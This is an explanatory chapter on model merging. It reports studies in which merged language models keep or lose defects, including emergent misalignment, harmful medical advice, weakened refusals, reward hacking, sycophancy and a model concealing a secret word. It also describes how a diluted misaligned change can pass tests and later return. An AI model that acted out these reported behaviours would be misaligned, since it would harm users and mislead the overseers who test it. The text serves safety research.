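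Recombination clears out defects in the same way. In the example with eight places, each parent has four sound genes that the other lacks, and a clean child inherits all eight.

Gilestro looked for the effect in language models. He trained three LoRA adapters for the same base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and merged them. With a base model of 0.5 billion weights, the merged model answered 65% of all questions correctly over five training runs, compared with 59% for the best single adapter. With 7 billion weights, the figures were 87% and 81% over three runs. With an unrelated base model of 1.7 billion weights, they were 66% and 61%.

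The merged models' main strength was that they were competent at all three kinds of task, while each specialist was poor at one or more. At 0.5 billion weights, the plain average beat the best specialist overall in four runs out of five, which could be chance (p = 0.09), while the advantage of TIES was statistically clear (p = 0.006). The two kinds of merge did not differ detectably.

When the tasks were made harder, the advantage disappeared. At 7 billion weights, the plain average scored 41%, the same as the best specialist, while routing scored 50% and was ahead in all three runs. At 1.7 billion weights, the average scored 17%, below the best specialist in every run, and routing scored 33%. Gilestro attributes the difference to headroom, the gap between the average's score and what the specialists could achieve together if every question reached the right one. The 7-billion-weight base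 model could already do much of what the easy tasks required, so diluting the specialists' skills did little harm. The hard tasks depended on what each specialist had learned, and the average kept too little of it.

Gilestro trained two small image classifiers from a common parent on different categories of image until each had forgotten the other's categories and scored about 50% overall. Averaging their weights produced a network that scored 95.5%, so both sets of skills evidently survived even though averaging halved each network's changes from the parent.

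That success is a reason to be cautious about relying on averaging to remove value defects. Averaging combines skills when a diluted change is still enough to produce the behaviour, but it removes a defect only when the diluted change is too weak to produce it. If a third of an adapter's change is enough to solve list puzzles, a third of the change that makes a model sycophantic may be enough to make it flatter people. Averaging can both combine skills and remove defects only if the parents' skills withstand dilution better than their defects do.

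## When averaging models cancels their defects

Averaging models dilutes a defect that only one parent has but preserves a defect that all the parents share. A formula from statistics covers the cases in between.

### The averaging formula

Suppose a number records how far a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. For agreement with users, zero would be exactly right, a positive number would mean flattery, and a negative one needless contradiction. Let μ be the shift common to all N models, σ² the variance of their individual departures around it, and ρ the correlation between any two models' individual departures. If the merged model's departure is the average of its parents', its expected square is

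μ² + σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Averaging leaves μ unchanged because the mean of N equal numbers is that number. The variance of the average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N². That gives [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N², which simplifies to the second term. The table shows the results for μ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| Models averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
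| 4 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Averaging four uncorrelated models removes most of the expected squared departure, and adding more brings it closer to the 0.25 that comes from μ. When the correlation is 0.5, averaging four models removes much less, and the expected squared departure never falls below 0.75, however many models are averaged.

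The formula averages behaviours, whereas merging averages weights. The two agree only if behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the weights over the distance between the parents. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the formula for merged networks that accounts for this condition with an error term, which grows with the square of the parents' distance from their average.

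Their experiments on image recognition fit the formula. They compared averages of up to 60 networks from separate training runs with averages of up to 60 checkpoints from a single run. The separate networks shared fewer mistakes, and their average gradually came to outperform the single-run average as more were added. But when the training settings differed too much, the average could do worse than the networks that went into it. Averaging also failed on a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label was reversed at test time. Networks that have all learned to rely on colour share that error, so it is part of μ.

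### Why parents share defects

Parents suitable for averaging usually have a common base model, so any defect in it that fine-tuning leaves alone is present in every parent.

Parent models tend to merge best when fine-tuning changed them in similar ways. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) examined every pair among 70 versions of an image model and found that merging worked when the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions and failed when they conflicted. But if two parents acquired a defect through similar changes, merging would preserve it along with their skills. A developer who chooses parents for their compatibility could therefore select ones with the same defects.

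Training data are another source of correlated defects. Many developers distil from the same few strong models, so their students can copy the same faults. Hidden traits pass most reliably between models with a common base, so the students most suitable for merging are also the most likely to share a hidden trait from a common teacher.

Fine-tuning may also damage refusals in much the same way whatever the task. Every first fine-tune by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado weakened refusals. In the formula, damage common to all tasks counts towards μ.

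*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* offers a theoretical explanation, in which safety depends on a few sensitive directions among the billions the weights can move in. Fine-tuning may avoid these directions at first, but under certain conditions the curvature of the new task's error bends the weights' path towards them. Movement along them grows with the square of training time, and the harm grows with the square of that movement, so doubling the training time early on multiplies the harm by 16.

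This would explain why unrelated tasks damage the same part of a model, but it leaves open whether they push that part in the same direction. Because harm depends on the square of the movement, two fine-tunes that moved in opposite directions would both lose safety, and their average could regain it. If both moved in the same direction, averaging would recover none of the lost safety.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) gives a reason to expect a common direction. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four datasets with identical answers but differently worded instructions. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four datasets. Training on them raised its harmfulness score from 1.01 to 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively. Training a model to answer requests it would have refused apparently weakens its refusals in general, and developers in different fields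 could do this by accident.

The damage may still differ in detail between fine-tunes. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes two changes inside a model that could weaken refusals: harmful requests may stop activating the internal pattern that leads to a refusal, or the pattern itself may change. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that safety occupies a separate set of directions, and cites studies in which freezing the weights that seemed most important for safety did not preserve it. If fine-tunes can weaken refusals by several routes, ρ may be well below one. The theory doesn't give its value, so a developer would have to measure it for the models in question.

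### Models with different shortcuts

In *Fuse to Forget* (2023), Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava ran an early test of whether averaging removes what the parent models do not share. They trained copies of BERT, a small language model from Google, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In part of each copy's training data, they inserted made-up words that gave away the answer under a simple rule. For example, one copy could rely on which of two words appeared, and another on which came last. Each copy learned its own shortcut with more than 95% accuracy.

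Averaging six such models removed nearly all the shortcuts, and the merged model scored close to chance on examples that only a shortcut could solve. It did slightly better than its parents on ordinary reviews. A single model trained on all six datasets still learned most of the shortcuts.

Zaman and colleagues also trained two models that shared one shortcut and each had another of its own. Averaging the models removed the unshared shortcuts but kept the shared one, with a small drop in accuracy. When they moved gradually from one parent's weights to the other's, unshared shortcuts had disappeared by the midpoint. This fits the case in which a defect does no harm until it is well above half strength.

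The same approach also reduced social bias. One classifier of tweets had learned to associate its labels with the author's age and another with the author's gender. Merging them reduced the gap between age groups from 0.185 to 0.063 and the gap between genders from 0.122 to 0.047, with almost no loss of accuracy. But Zaman and colleagues used a different mixing ratio for each result, so no single merged model achieved both. They also point out that merging gives each classifier some of the other's bias.

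In a third experiment, averaging caused only partial forgetting. Three copies of GPT-2 each memorised 3,000 news texts, of which 1,000 were common to all three. A score of 1 means that a model has memorised a text no better than the original GPT-2, and lower scores mean more memorisation. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own texts. The averaged model scored 0.24 on the common texts and about 0.66 on texts that only one copy had memorised, so some memorisation of those texts remained.

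The experiments used small models and artificial shortcuts, so they do not show whether averaging also removes sycophancy or deception from a modern chatbot.

### Misaligned parents

Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested this more directly in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, using adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Each adapter gave its base model two defects: the narrow harm it had been trained to do, and emergent misalignment, the broader misbehaviour that such training can cause on unrelated questions.

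Zhou and Rodolà merged a medical adapter with either a financial adapter or a harmless one scaled to the medical adapter's size. They measured retention, the share of the broad misalignment that remained after merging. When both parents were misaligned, 100% retention means that the merged model's misalignment rate equals the weighted average of its parents' rates.

| Partner's share of the merge | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner |
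|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

An equal mix of the misaligned medical and financial adapters kept 95% and 92% of the parents' broad misalignment, while an equal mix with a harmless partner kept about 1%. The medical and financial adapters had learned from different data but behaved, for this defect, like parents with a large common shift, so different training data do not guarantee different defects.

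Merging with the harmless partner reduced misalignment much more than the averaging formula would suggest. If behaviour changed in proportion to the weights, an equal mix would have kept half the misalignment. For defects of this kind, assuming proportionality understates how well averaging works.

### Why a merged model can look safer than it is

Broad misalignment faded before the narrow harm did. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the merge on Qwen, the model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two defects in 28 combinations of adapter and mixing ratio. The narrow harm survived significantly better in 22 of them, and neither defect did in the other six. Merging with two other harmless adapters, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieving information, produced the same pattern.

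A developer who merged a suspect medical model with a sound one and tested the result only on general questions might conclude that the problem was gone, while the merged model still gave patients dangerous advice. Tests of a merged model should therefore cover the specialty of every parent model.

The narrow behaviour seems to last longer because the adapter stores it more redundantly. When Zhou and Rodolà deleted a random 40% of an adapter's weight changes, the narrow harm fell to roughly 30% of its original level on Qwen and 20% on Llama, while broad misalignment never exceeded about 10%. Both behaviours depended mainly on the largest changes. On Qwen, keeping only the largest quarter preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm, while a random quarter preserved neither.

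The strength of the partner adapter also matters. Without the scaling, a merge with only 10% of the retrieval adapter removed both defects at once. Merging with the mathematics adapter did not, and the gap between the two defects remained.

### Results by merging method

Zhou and Rodolà used five methods to repeat the merge with a harmless partner. The table shows how much of each defect remained when the partner's share was 20%.

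| Method | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 55% | 70% | 44% | 69% |
| DARE | 56% | 76% | 43% | 69% |
| Keeping only the largest changes | 40% | 70% | 37% | 61% |
| DARE, then TIES | 39% | 59% | 33% | 49% |
| TIES | 26% | 50% | 14% | 36% |

TIES, which was designed to protect each parent's skills, removed more of both defects than the other methods did. In the earlier arithmetic, TIES kept every defect at full strength, but that assumed that only one parent had changed the weights behind each defect and that the developer applied the merged changes in full. Two adapters for the same model change many of the same weights, so TIES may often discard the harmful change in favour of the other parent's. TIES is still not a targeted remedy, because it would probably weaken useful skills in the same way.

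### Abilities that merging could not create

Merging also failed to produce an ability that was weak in both parents. Zhou and Rodolà studied activation oracles, adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's internal activity. One parent had learned to classify that activity and the other to answer questions about hidden instructions. A third oracle, trained on both tasks together, identified in 23.7% of cases a secret word that another model was concealing. Neither parent exceeded 9.5%, and merges of the two scored between 6.2% and 12.6%.

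Even the best combination of the parents' weight changes reproduced only 37% of the jointly trained oracle's change, measured by squared size, so the failure was not due to a poor choice of mixing ratio. The rest of the oracle's change scored 0% alone, but gradually adding it back restored the full ability.

Merging separately trained parents might therefore be unable to produce a safeguard, or a harmful behaviour, that arises only from training on several things together, although this is an extrapolation from a single ability.

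These results come from LoRA adapters, so merges of fully fine-tuned models might behave differently. An AI judge decided which answers were misaligned. A second AI judge, from another developer, rated 621 answers and agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One person rated 62 answers and agreed with the first judge at 0.80. Zhou and Rodolà had to write their own test questions for the financial adapters, and they regard the medical results as the main evidence.

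### Averaging the models that teach values

Developers can also average reward models, which many use to train a chatbot's values. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers. Developers train the chatbot to earn high scores, but it may learn reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring without giving better answers.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard et al., 2024) averaged the weights of up to ten reward models that shared a starting point, then used the result to train a model that writes summaries. In 79.4% of comparisons, an AI judge preferred its summaries to those of a model trained with the best single reward model. Reward hacking also set in later than it did with a single reward model.

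Averaging the reward models' weights removed individual quirks more thoroughly than averaging their scores. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network, in which one layer detects a feature and the next uses it. If one training run in ten picks up a quirk, averaging many runs' scores leaves the quirk with a tenth of its full influence. Averaging their weights shrinks both the detection and the use to a tenth, which leaves 0.1 × 0.1, or a hundredth. In deeper networks the influence could shrink further, which may help explain why so little broad misalignment survived an equal merge with a harmless model. A quirk present in every run keeps its full influence with both methods.

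To test this, the researchers swapped a quarter of the preference labels in the training data. The weight average memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the score average did, and was more accurate on new summaries. However, Ramé and colleagues warn that if every reward model favours long summaries, their average probably will too.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested averaging on reward models that shared a defect. They trained a chatbot so that its better answers tended to include the word "AI", then collected preferences between its answers. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. The reward models all learned from these data, so they all came to favour the word.

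Training with the averaged reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from about 19% to 100%. Two other methods for making reward models more robust limited the share to 59% and 67%, but improved the answers much less. Averaging thus improved the answers without reducing the bias that the models shared. Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked quality and bias, and leave open whether this link arises in ordinary training.

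Newer methods follow the same principle. *UMM-RM* (2025) splits a reward model into several specialised parts, trains them and merges them back into one. It reports less reward hacking than with an ordinary reward model, and suggests that merging may reduce reliance on misleading features that only one part has learned. Merging would not help with misleading features that all the parts share.

### Whether a diluted defect can return

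A merged model that no longer shows a defect may still carry part of the weight change that caused it. Suppose M is the change that makes one model misaligned, and B and C are the changes in two harmless models. Two developers each merge the misaligned model with one of the harmless ones:

child 1 = base + ½M + ½B

child 2 = base + ½M + ½C

Going by the results of Zhou and Rodolà, both children might show about 1% of the original broad misalignment and pass a test for it. If a third developer averages them, the result is

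grandchild = base + ½M + ¼B + ¼C

The second merge dilutes the harmless changes again but leaves M at half strength, because both children carry it. If B and C had been suppressing the misalignment, it could reappear after this merge. With task arithmetic and λ = 1, the grandchild gets all of M, even though both of its parents seemed sound.

Merging also makes later merges less effective. If the three original models' individual departures are independent and equally large, the two children's departures have a correlation of 0.5. In the table for the averaging formula, averaging four models with that correlation is much less effective than averaging four unrelated ones.

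Further training might also bring back a diluted defect. If broad misalignment appeared once a model had 60% of M, a child that already had half of M would need only another 10%, a sixth of what a model with none of M would need. Ordinary fine-tuning would not necessarily move the weights in that direction, but a small amount of bad data might.

In the merging experiments, the merged models were not merged again or trained further. The nearest evidence is the chain of owl-loving models, whose later students still carried traces of a preference they did not always show. The partly remembered news texts show that averaging can leave traces too. A direct test would train a merged model and a never-misaligned one on the same few examples of bad advice and compare how soon each became broadly misaligned.

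## When merged models interfere with each other

Merging can also create faults that neither parent had. Suppose one developer trains a model to answer two-way questions with "yes" or "no", and another trains a copy of the same base model to answer with "1" or "2". Each model works well for its own users, but a model made by averaging their weights may not answer reliably in either format.

Hybrids between species can fail in a similar way. Horses and donkeys are fertile, but their hybrids, such as mules, are usually sterile. In the standard explanation, a population splits in two and each half acquires a change in a different gene. Each change is harmless among the genes it arose with, but no animal has carried both, so selection has never removed combinations that clash. Geneticists call these clashes Bateson–Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibilities, partly after the Muller of Muller's ratchet.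 Ten changes in each lineage make 100 untested pairs, and 20 make 400, so the expected number of clashes grows with the square of the divergence. Gilestro tested whether models also become incompatible simply by diverging.

### Three causes of a bad merge

One cause of interference is that two networks can have the same units in different orders. Suppose a network has one unit that responds to curves and raises the output by 1, and another that responds to straight lines and lowers it by 1. A second network has the same two units in reverse order. In the averaged network, each unit responds weakly to both curves and lines but changes the output by (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the network outputs zero for every image. Swapping the second network's units before averaging solves the problem, because the two networks then have identical weights.

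Models fine-tuned from the same base model usually keep its order of units, but their training can change the same weight in opposite directions. If medical training raises a weight by 4 and programming training lowers it by 4, averaging returns it to its original value, and both skills may suffer. This can happen even when the skills are compatible, because one model uses the weight for medicine and the other uses it for code. TIES avoids the cancellation by keeping only the change in one direction and discarding the other.

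Parents can also give contradictory answers to the same question. The merged model can't match both, so it must be wrong by at least one parent's standard and may be wrong by both. No reordering of units or choice of merging method can prevent this.

### Gilestro's isolation experiments

Gilestro separated the effect of unit order from that of contradictory answers in small image classifiers. He measured the barrier, which is how much the error rises when two networks are averaged. For networks trained on the same task from different random starts, the barrier was 0.04. Reordering and rescaling one network's units to match the other's reduced it to 0.001. He then trained two networks on the same images but labeled some categories differently for one of them. The barrier was 0.50 both before and after realignment, and the averaged network was useless.

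The merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03 as the share of categories with conflicting labels increased. The realignment procedure may miss better matches between units, so its failure alone doesn't prove that the barrier to merging was permanent. But even perfectly matched units would still have been trained on conflicting labels.

Training the models separately did not by itself harm the merge. The two classifiers that had forgotten each other's categories still merged into a network that scored 95.5%, even after separate training that lasted 6.4 times as long as their common parent's. So the incompatibilities that arise between species without any direct conflict did not appear in these networks.

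Gilestro found similar results with language models. He taught two specialists opposite conventions for requests such as "sort this list", which doesn't specify an order. With full conflict, the merged model scored 2%, 12% and 16% on these questions in three training runs, while the parents scored 23% to 25%. The parents' scores were low, so accuracy had less room to fall than in the image experiment. Specialists trained on separate tasks merged better the longer he trained them. The merged model's accuracy on their tasks rose from 76% after the parents had made one pass through their data to 95% after 12 passes.

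### Whether longer training makes models incompatible

Other researchers have found that longer training does harm most merges, even though it improves the parent models. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained image models on eight tasks and language models on seven, for between 2 and 2,048 steps, and merged the results. On the language tasks, the fully fine-tuned parents' average accuracy rose from 78.2% at 256 steps to 81.9% at 2,048. Over those steps, the merged models lost at least 2.4 percentage points with every method except the plain average.

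Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found that the effect of longer training depends on the merging method. They trained adapters for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on mathematics, programming, following instructions, multilingual tasks and safety. They trained each adapter for between a quarter and five times its optimum, the number of steps that gave the lowest error on held-out data. Plain averages of the longest-trained adapters scored an average of 14 to 23 points lower on the four skills. TIES did best with adapters trained well past their optimum.

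The table compares short and long training. For the image models, short training means stopping early and long training means 2,048 steps. For Qwen, short training is a quarter of the optimum and long training is five times the optimum.

| Parents | Measure | Method | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fully fine-tuned image models | Accuracy | Plain average | 64.5% | 65.9% |
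| Eight fully fine-tuned image models | Accuracy | TIES | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Eight image models with LoRA adapters | Accuracy | Plain average | 65.6% | 60.3% |
| Eight image models with LoRA adapters | Accuracy | TIES | 67.1% | 50.7% |
| Five adapters for Qwen 3.5 4B | Harmful requests refused | Plain average | 24.0% | 6.0% |
| Five adapters for Qwen 3.5 4B | Harmful requests refused | TIES | 51.5% | 64.0% |

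The last two rows concern a value, refusing harmful requests, which one of the five Qwen adapters had learned. The merged model refused either 6% or 64% of these requests, depending on the combination of merging method and training length.

Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to memorisation. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the image examples accounted for more than half of the remaining training error. Including a hard example in the training data raised a model's confidence in the correct label by 0.21 at step 256 and by 0.45 at step 2,048, so the models were increasingly learning individual exceptions. Over the same period, the parents' weight changes conflicted more often. More than half of the examples the merged models forgot were among the hardest 30%. But leaving the hardest examples out of training made the merges worse, so some of what the parents memorised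 was useful.

The two studies disagree most about TIES. Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesize that it filters out the small or conflicting changes that overtraining adds. This hypothesis doesn't explain why long training hurt TIES more than any other method when Horoi and colleagues merged LoRA adapters. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that their own experiments used larger models, a constant learning rate and adapters of rank 16 instead of 8. Horoi and colleagues had found less damage at higher ranks.

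Gilestro also merged only two parent language models in this test, whereas the other researchers merged five to eight, so a plain average diluted each parent's changes much more in their merges. His tasks were computer-generated puzzles with exact answers, which probably contain few exceptions or labelling errors to memorise. His shortest training runs may also have left the parents with much still to learn. Nobody has varied these factors together to find out which matter.

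The image experiments by Horoi and colleagues show that models can interfere without contradicting each other. Each image task had its own final layer, which turned the network's internal activity into that task's labels, so labels from different tasks could not conflict in the merged model. The damage probably came from conflicting weight changes. Gilestro concludes that merging breaks because of conflicting conventions, not divergence. His conclusion fits his own experiments, but it isn't a general rule.

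### Predicting a bad merge

If contradictory answers cause much of the damage, developers should be able to predict it by comparing the parents' answers. Gilestro tested this on 39 pairs of language-model specialists, made from 13 training conditions with three random seeds each. Some pairs had learned contradictory conventions, some had trained on the same questions without conflict, and some had trained for longer on separate tasks. Before merging each pair, he asked both parents the same questions and counted how often their answers differed.

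He then measured the merge penalty, which is how far the merged model's average score falls below that of its two parents when each parent answers only the task it trained on. For example, if one parent scores 90% on arithmetic and the other scores 80% on puzzles, their average is 85%, so a merged model that averages 70% has a penalty of 15 points.

Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the penalty, where 1 would mean that pairs that disagreed more always had a larger penalty and 0 would mean no such tendency. The correlation was still 0.35 to 0.40 when he predicted each condition from the others. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but many pairs did better or worse than it would suggest.

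The similarity of the parents' weight changes reflected shared training data. It had first seemed to be a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.60, but the pairs in that comparison differed only in conflict and training length. The pairs that contradicted each other had also trained on the same questions, which makes weight changes similar. When Gilestro added pairs that shared questions and agreed on the answers, the correlation fell to 0.03.

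Gilestro expected confident disagreements to be more informative, since a parent may give a different answer because it doesn't know the right one. Counting only confident disagreements raised the correlation to just 0.46. With 39 pairs, the differences between individual predictors were not statistically significant, so the test does not firmly establish that questioning the parents works better than comparing their weights.

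Similar weight changes were associated with successful merges among the 70 image models in *Model soups need only one ingredient*. But those models had all learned the same labels for the same images, so there were no contradictory conventions to detect. Similarity may predict success among models trained on one task without revealing conflict between models trained on different tasks.

Other measures compare the parents' internal representations. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measures how much two image models treat the same examples as close neighbours, across 392 merges. Pairs that needed more training or a stronger partner retained an average of 57% of their performance, and pairs limited by their base model's pre-training retained 56%, so a poor result doesn't indicate which remedy to try.

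Sakana AI's researchers note that the field has no standard measure of compatibility. They suggest that models that merge regularly will stay compatible, because a model that diverged too far would produce no viable offspring. Populations that never merge with each other could become separate species. Neither they nor Gilestro has observed this happening without conflict.

### Damage that average scores can miss

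Developers of public models rarely coordinate their conventions, so their models may conflict. Hitit and colleagues chose such models partly because their objectives might overlap or clash. Apart from task arithmetic, the merging methods they tried generally did not notably improve on the base model, though several were designed to reduce interference. Conflict could explain this, but so could dilution, and they did not measure how often the parent models contradicted each other.

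Merging can also do damage that a benchmark average does not show. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) studied merges meant to bring models closer to varied human preferences. They used 16 models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights and three merging methods, including TIES. Parts of the merged models' text sometimes degenerated, which usually means becoming repetitive or incoherent, even when overall performance appeared to improve.

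### Lineages with different values

Two developers can teach their models different rules for the same moral or safety question. Suppose a user asks for the largest safe dose of a painkiller. One developer's models state the dose, and the other's refer the user to a pharmacist. Neither lineage has a value defect by its own developer's standard, but their answers conflict the way Gilestro's sorting conventions do. A merged model might follow one rule, switch between them depending on the question's wording, or give a muddled answer.

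No published experiment appears to have merged two language models that had learned opposite moral rules and then scored the result. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (Ji, 2026) has the nearest direct measurement, using networks with only 322 weights. Each network had to choose between keeping a promise to a small group and helping a larger one. Ji trained two networks from the same starting point, one to keep the promise and the other to help the larger group, then averaged the two. He repeated this with 12 pairs.

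The averaged models still answered every factual question correctly and made the right choice whenever the parents agreed. When the parents disagreed, the averaged models broke the promise in the three test cases where this would help three more people and kept it in the two where it would help only one more. Neither parent had learned this compromise, and Ji had not chosen it.

This result is much milder than the collapse of Gilestro's image classifiers, perhaps because the number of people helped is a matter of degree, so a merged network can settle between its parents. There are also only two options, so when the parents disagree, any choice matches one of them. Contradictory image labels have no middle position, and the merged network can choose a third label that neither parent would give. By the same reasoning, lineages that differ over how much risk to accept might merge into a compromise,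 while lineages that follow incompatible procedures might not. Networks this small are weak evidence for either prediction.

Experiments on control and driving models suggest that the parents' history also matters. *LEMUR* (2026) describes controllers for a simulated running robot that were trained for two teachers, one who weighted two goals 60 to 40 and one who weighted them 40 to 60. Averaging the controllers' weights did not produce an adequate compromise, even though the teachers' preferences were similar. The controllers had the same initial weights but no shared training to keep them close. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), the parents were fine-tuned from the same traffic model, one to be realistic and the other adversarial. Mixtures of the two scored about as well as a proportional compromise would, or better.

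In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two language models with different safety training. One had learned to grade how harmful a request was on a four-point scale, and the other to refuse harmful requests. Before merging, the first graded 77.0% of requests correctly and the second refused 88.0% of attacks. The merged models refused 81% to 85% of attacks but graded at most 12.9% of requests correctly, which is worse than guessing.

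The parents' weight changes were almost unrelated in direction, but the refusal model's changes were four to five times larger in each layer, partly because it had trained on about 29 times as many examples. Choudhary and colleagues therefore attribute the interference to this difference in size. But when they trained both models on equal amounts of data, grading accuracy still stayed at or below 10.5% with three of the four merging methods. With the fourth, DARE followed by TIES, accuracy recovered to 20.0%, but refusals fell to 29.2%. The parents' contradictory responses to attacks may also have contributed, since the grading model refused only 0.8% of the attacks that the refusal model had learned to refuse.

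If size decides which behaviour survives, the merged model may follow the rule of whichever developer trained harder, regardless of which rule is better. Song and Zheng recommend TIES for models with potentially conflicting values because it preserves the dominant signal in each weight, but that signal can come from the worse of the two values.

Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, trained small Llama models on dilemmas between honesty, justice and autonomy. For each pair of values, some models learned to prefer the first and others the second. They averaged the weight changes of two models with opposite preferences, assuming that the preferences would cancel and leave only the skill of answering in the right format. They then used this average to help reverse the preference of a third model. The reversed model usually had at least 80% of the accuracy that direct training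 would have given. The assumption therefore seems roughly right, and a plain merge of two opposed models might have little preference either way, though they did not test one.

Merging models with compatible values doesn't ensure that the merged model will draw the conclusions those values imply. If one model puts honesty above justice and another puts justice above autonomy, a consistent person who held both preferences would put honesty above autonomy. When models with preferences like these were merged, the results performed close to chance on the implied third preference.

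When a developer merges models to remove a defect, the parents have to disagree on some answers. Merging can stop Medic-2 from flattering patients only if the other parent answers those patients differently, so a rule against merging models that disagree would exclude the partners that could help. Disagreement doesn't always ruin the merge. When Zhou and Rodolà merged misaligned models with harmless ones in equal shares, the merged models behaved almost like the harmless parents on general questions. A developer can find where a merged model needs testing by asking both parents the same questions, but can't tell from their answers which parent the merged model will follow.

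## How merging spreads defects when selection does not test for them

Recombination only reshuffles harmful mutations, so removing them requires selection. Developers who merge models often select only for skill, so merging can spread a defect in one model's values to lineages that didn't have it.

### How a defect travels with a skill

Genes that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to a child together. If a useful mutation arises next to a slightly harmful one, carriers of both leave more offspring, and both mutations become common. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. It lasts until recombination separates the two mutations, which takes longer the closer together they are.

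A defect can hitchhike with a useful skill even when developers notice the defect and select against it. Suppose a defect reduces a model's offspring by a tenth (s = 0.1) but comes with a skill that doubles them. The model then has 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times as many offspring as models with neither, and the skill and the defect spread together from 1% of models to half of them in about eight generations.

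A weighted average links traits more tightly than a chromosome does, because it scales all of a parent's changes by the same factor. Lowering that factor can remove a defect without losing a skill only if the defect fades first, as broad misalignment did when Zhou and Rodolà diluted their misaligned models.

Defective parents are easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites a survey of 8,608 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

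### One defective parent among eight lineages

Suppose eight lineages share a base model, and one of them, X, has a weight change that the other seven lack. The change raises X's benchmark score from 60 to 80 and the share of harmful requests X answers from 5% to 65%. Both effects are proportional to how much of the change a model has, so a model with half of it scores 70 and answers 35% of harmful requests.

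The table shows the other seven lineages after three rounds of equal merges. Under the first rule, lineages are merged in pairs, the merged model replaces both, and the pairs change each round so that X's change reaches every lineage. Under the other two rules, each lineage is merged with the top scorer, X.

| Rule | Share of X's change | Benchmark score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
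| Rotate partners and keep every child | 12.5% | 62.5 | 12.5% |
| Merge with X and keep the child if it scores higher | 87.5% | 77.5 | 57.5% |
| The same, but reject a child that answers over 10% of harmful requests | 0% | 60 | 5% |

Without selection, a weak form of the defect reaches every lineage. Selecting for skill makes the defect more than four times as harmful, because each round moves the lineages closer to X. The safety test keeps out both the defect and the skill.

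A developer who wants the skill without the defect needs a child that inherits only the skill. Merging methods that treat layers differently can sometimes produce one. If 1 in 20 children made this way inherited only the skill, a developer who made 20 and tested them all would have a 64% chance of finding at least one.

If a defect appeared only when X's change was applied at well above half strength, the test would miss it, and all seven lineages would adopt half of the change in the first round.

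### Merges selected for skill

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) measured the safety of merged language models, which they believe no one had done before. They merged general-purpose chat models with expert models in biology, science or mathematics, and set the mixing ratios with Akiba and colleagues' evolutionary search. One version of the search scored candidates only on 1,000 questions from the experts' fields. Another added 1,000 harmful questions and counted refusals as correct.

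The researchers then gave each merged model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used a classifier to label the answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for merges made with TIES.

| Parents, with their own percentages | Search on skill alone | Search on skill and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (97.9), OpenBioLLM (48.3) | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral (91.5), MAmmoTH (64.8) | 61.6 | 78.1 |
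| Mistral (91.6), WizardMath (80.0), MAmmoTH (65.0) | 49.1 | 76.6 |

With Llama 3, the merge selected for skill fell between its parents in safety, as expected from blending. Both Mistral merges selected for skill were less safe than any of their parents. Interference between the parents' weight changes might explain that, but blending can't.

In the two-parent merges, the skill-only search produced less safe models than the search that included safety data, with no gain in skill. The biology score was 73.2 without the safety data and 73.6 with it, and the science score rose from 52.0 to 54.2 when the data were included.

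The quality of the skill test also mattered. The experts had written the 1,000 field questions themselves. When Hammoud and colleagues used real biology questions instead, the Llama 3 merge gave 89.7% safe answers without any safety data. For the three-parent merge, a manual search for the best benchmark accuracy found a model with 76.5% safe answers, almost the same as the search with safety data. Selecting for skill therefore does not reliably preserve safety, and the damage can be anywhere from slight to severe.

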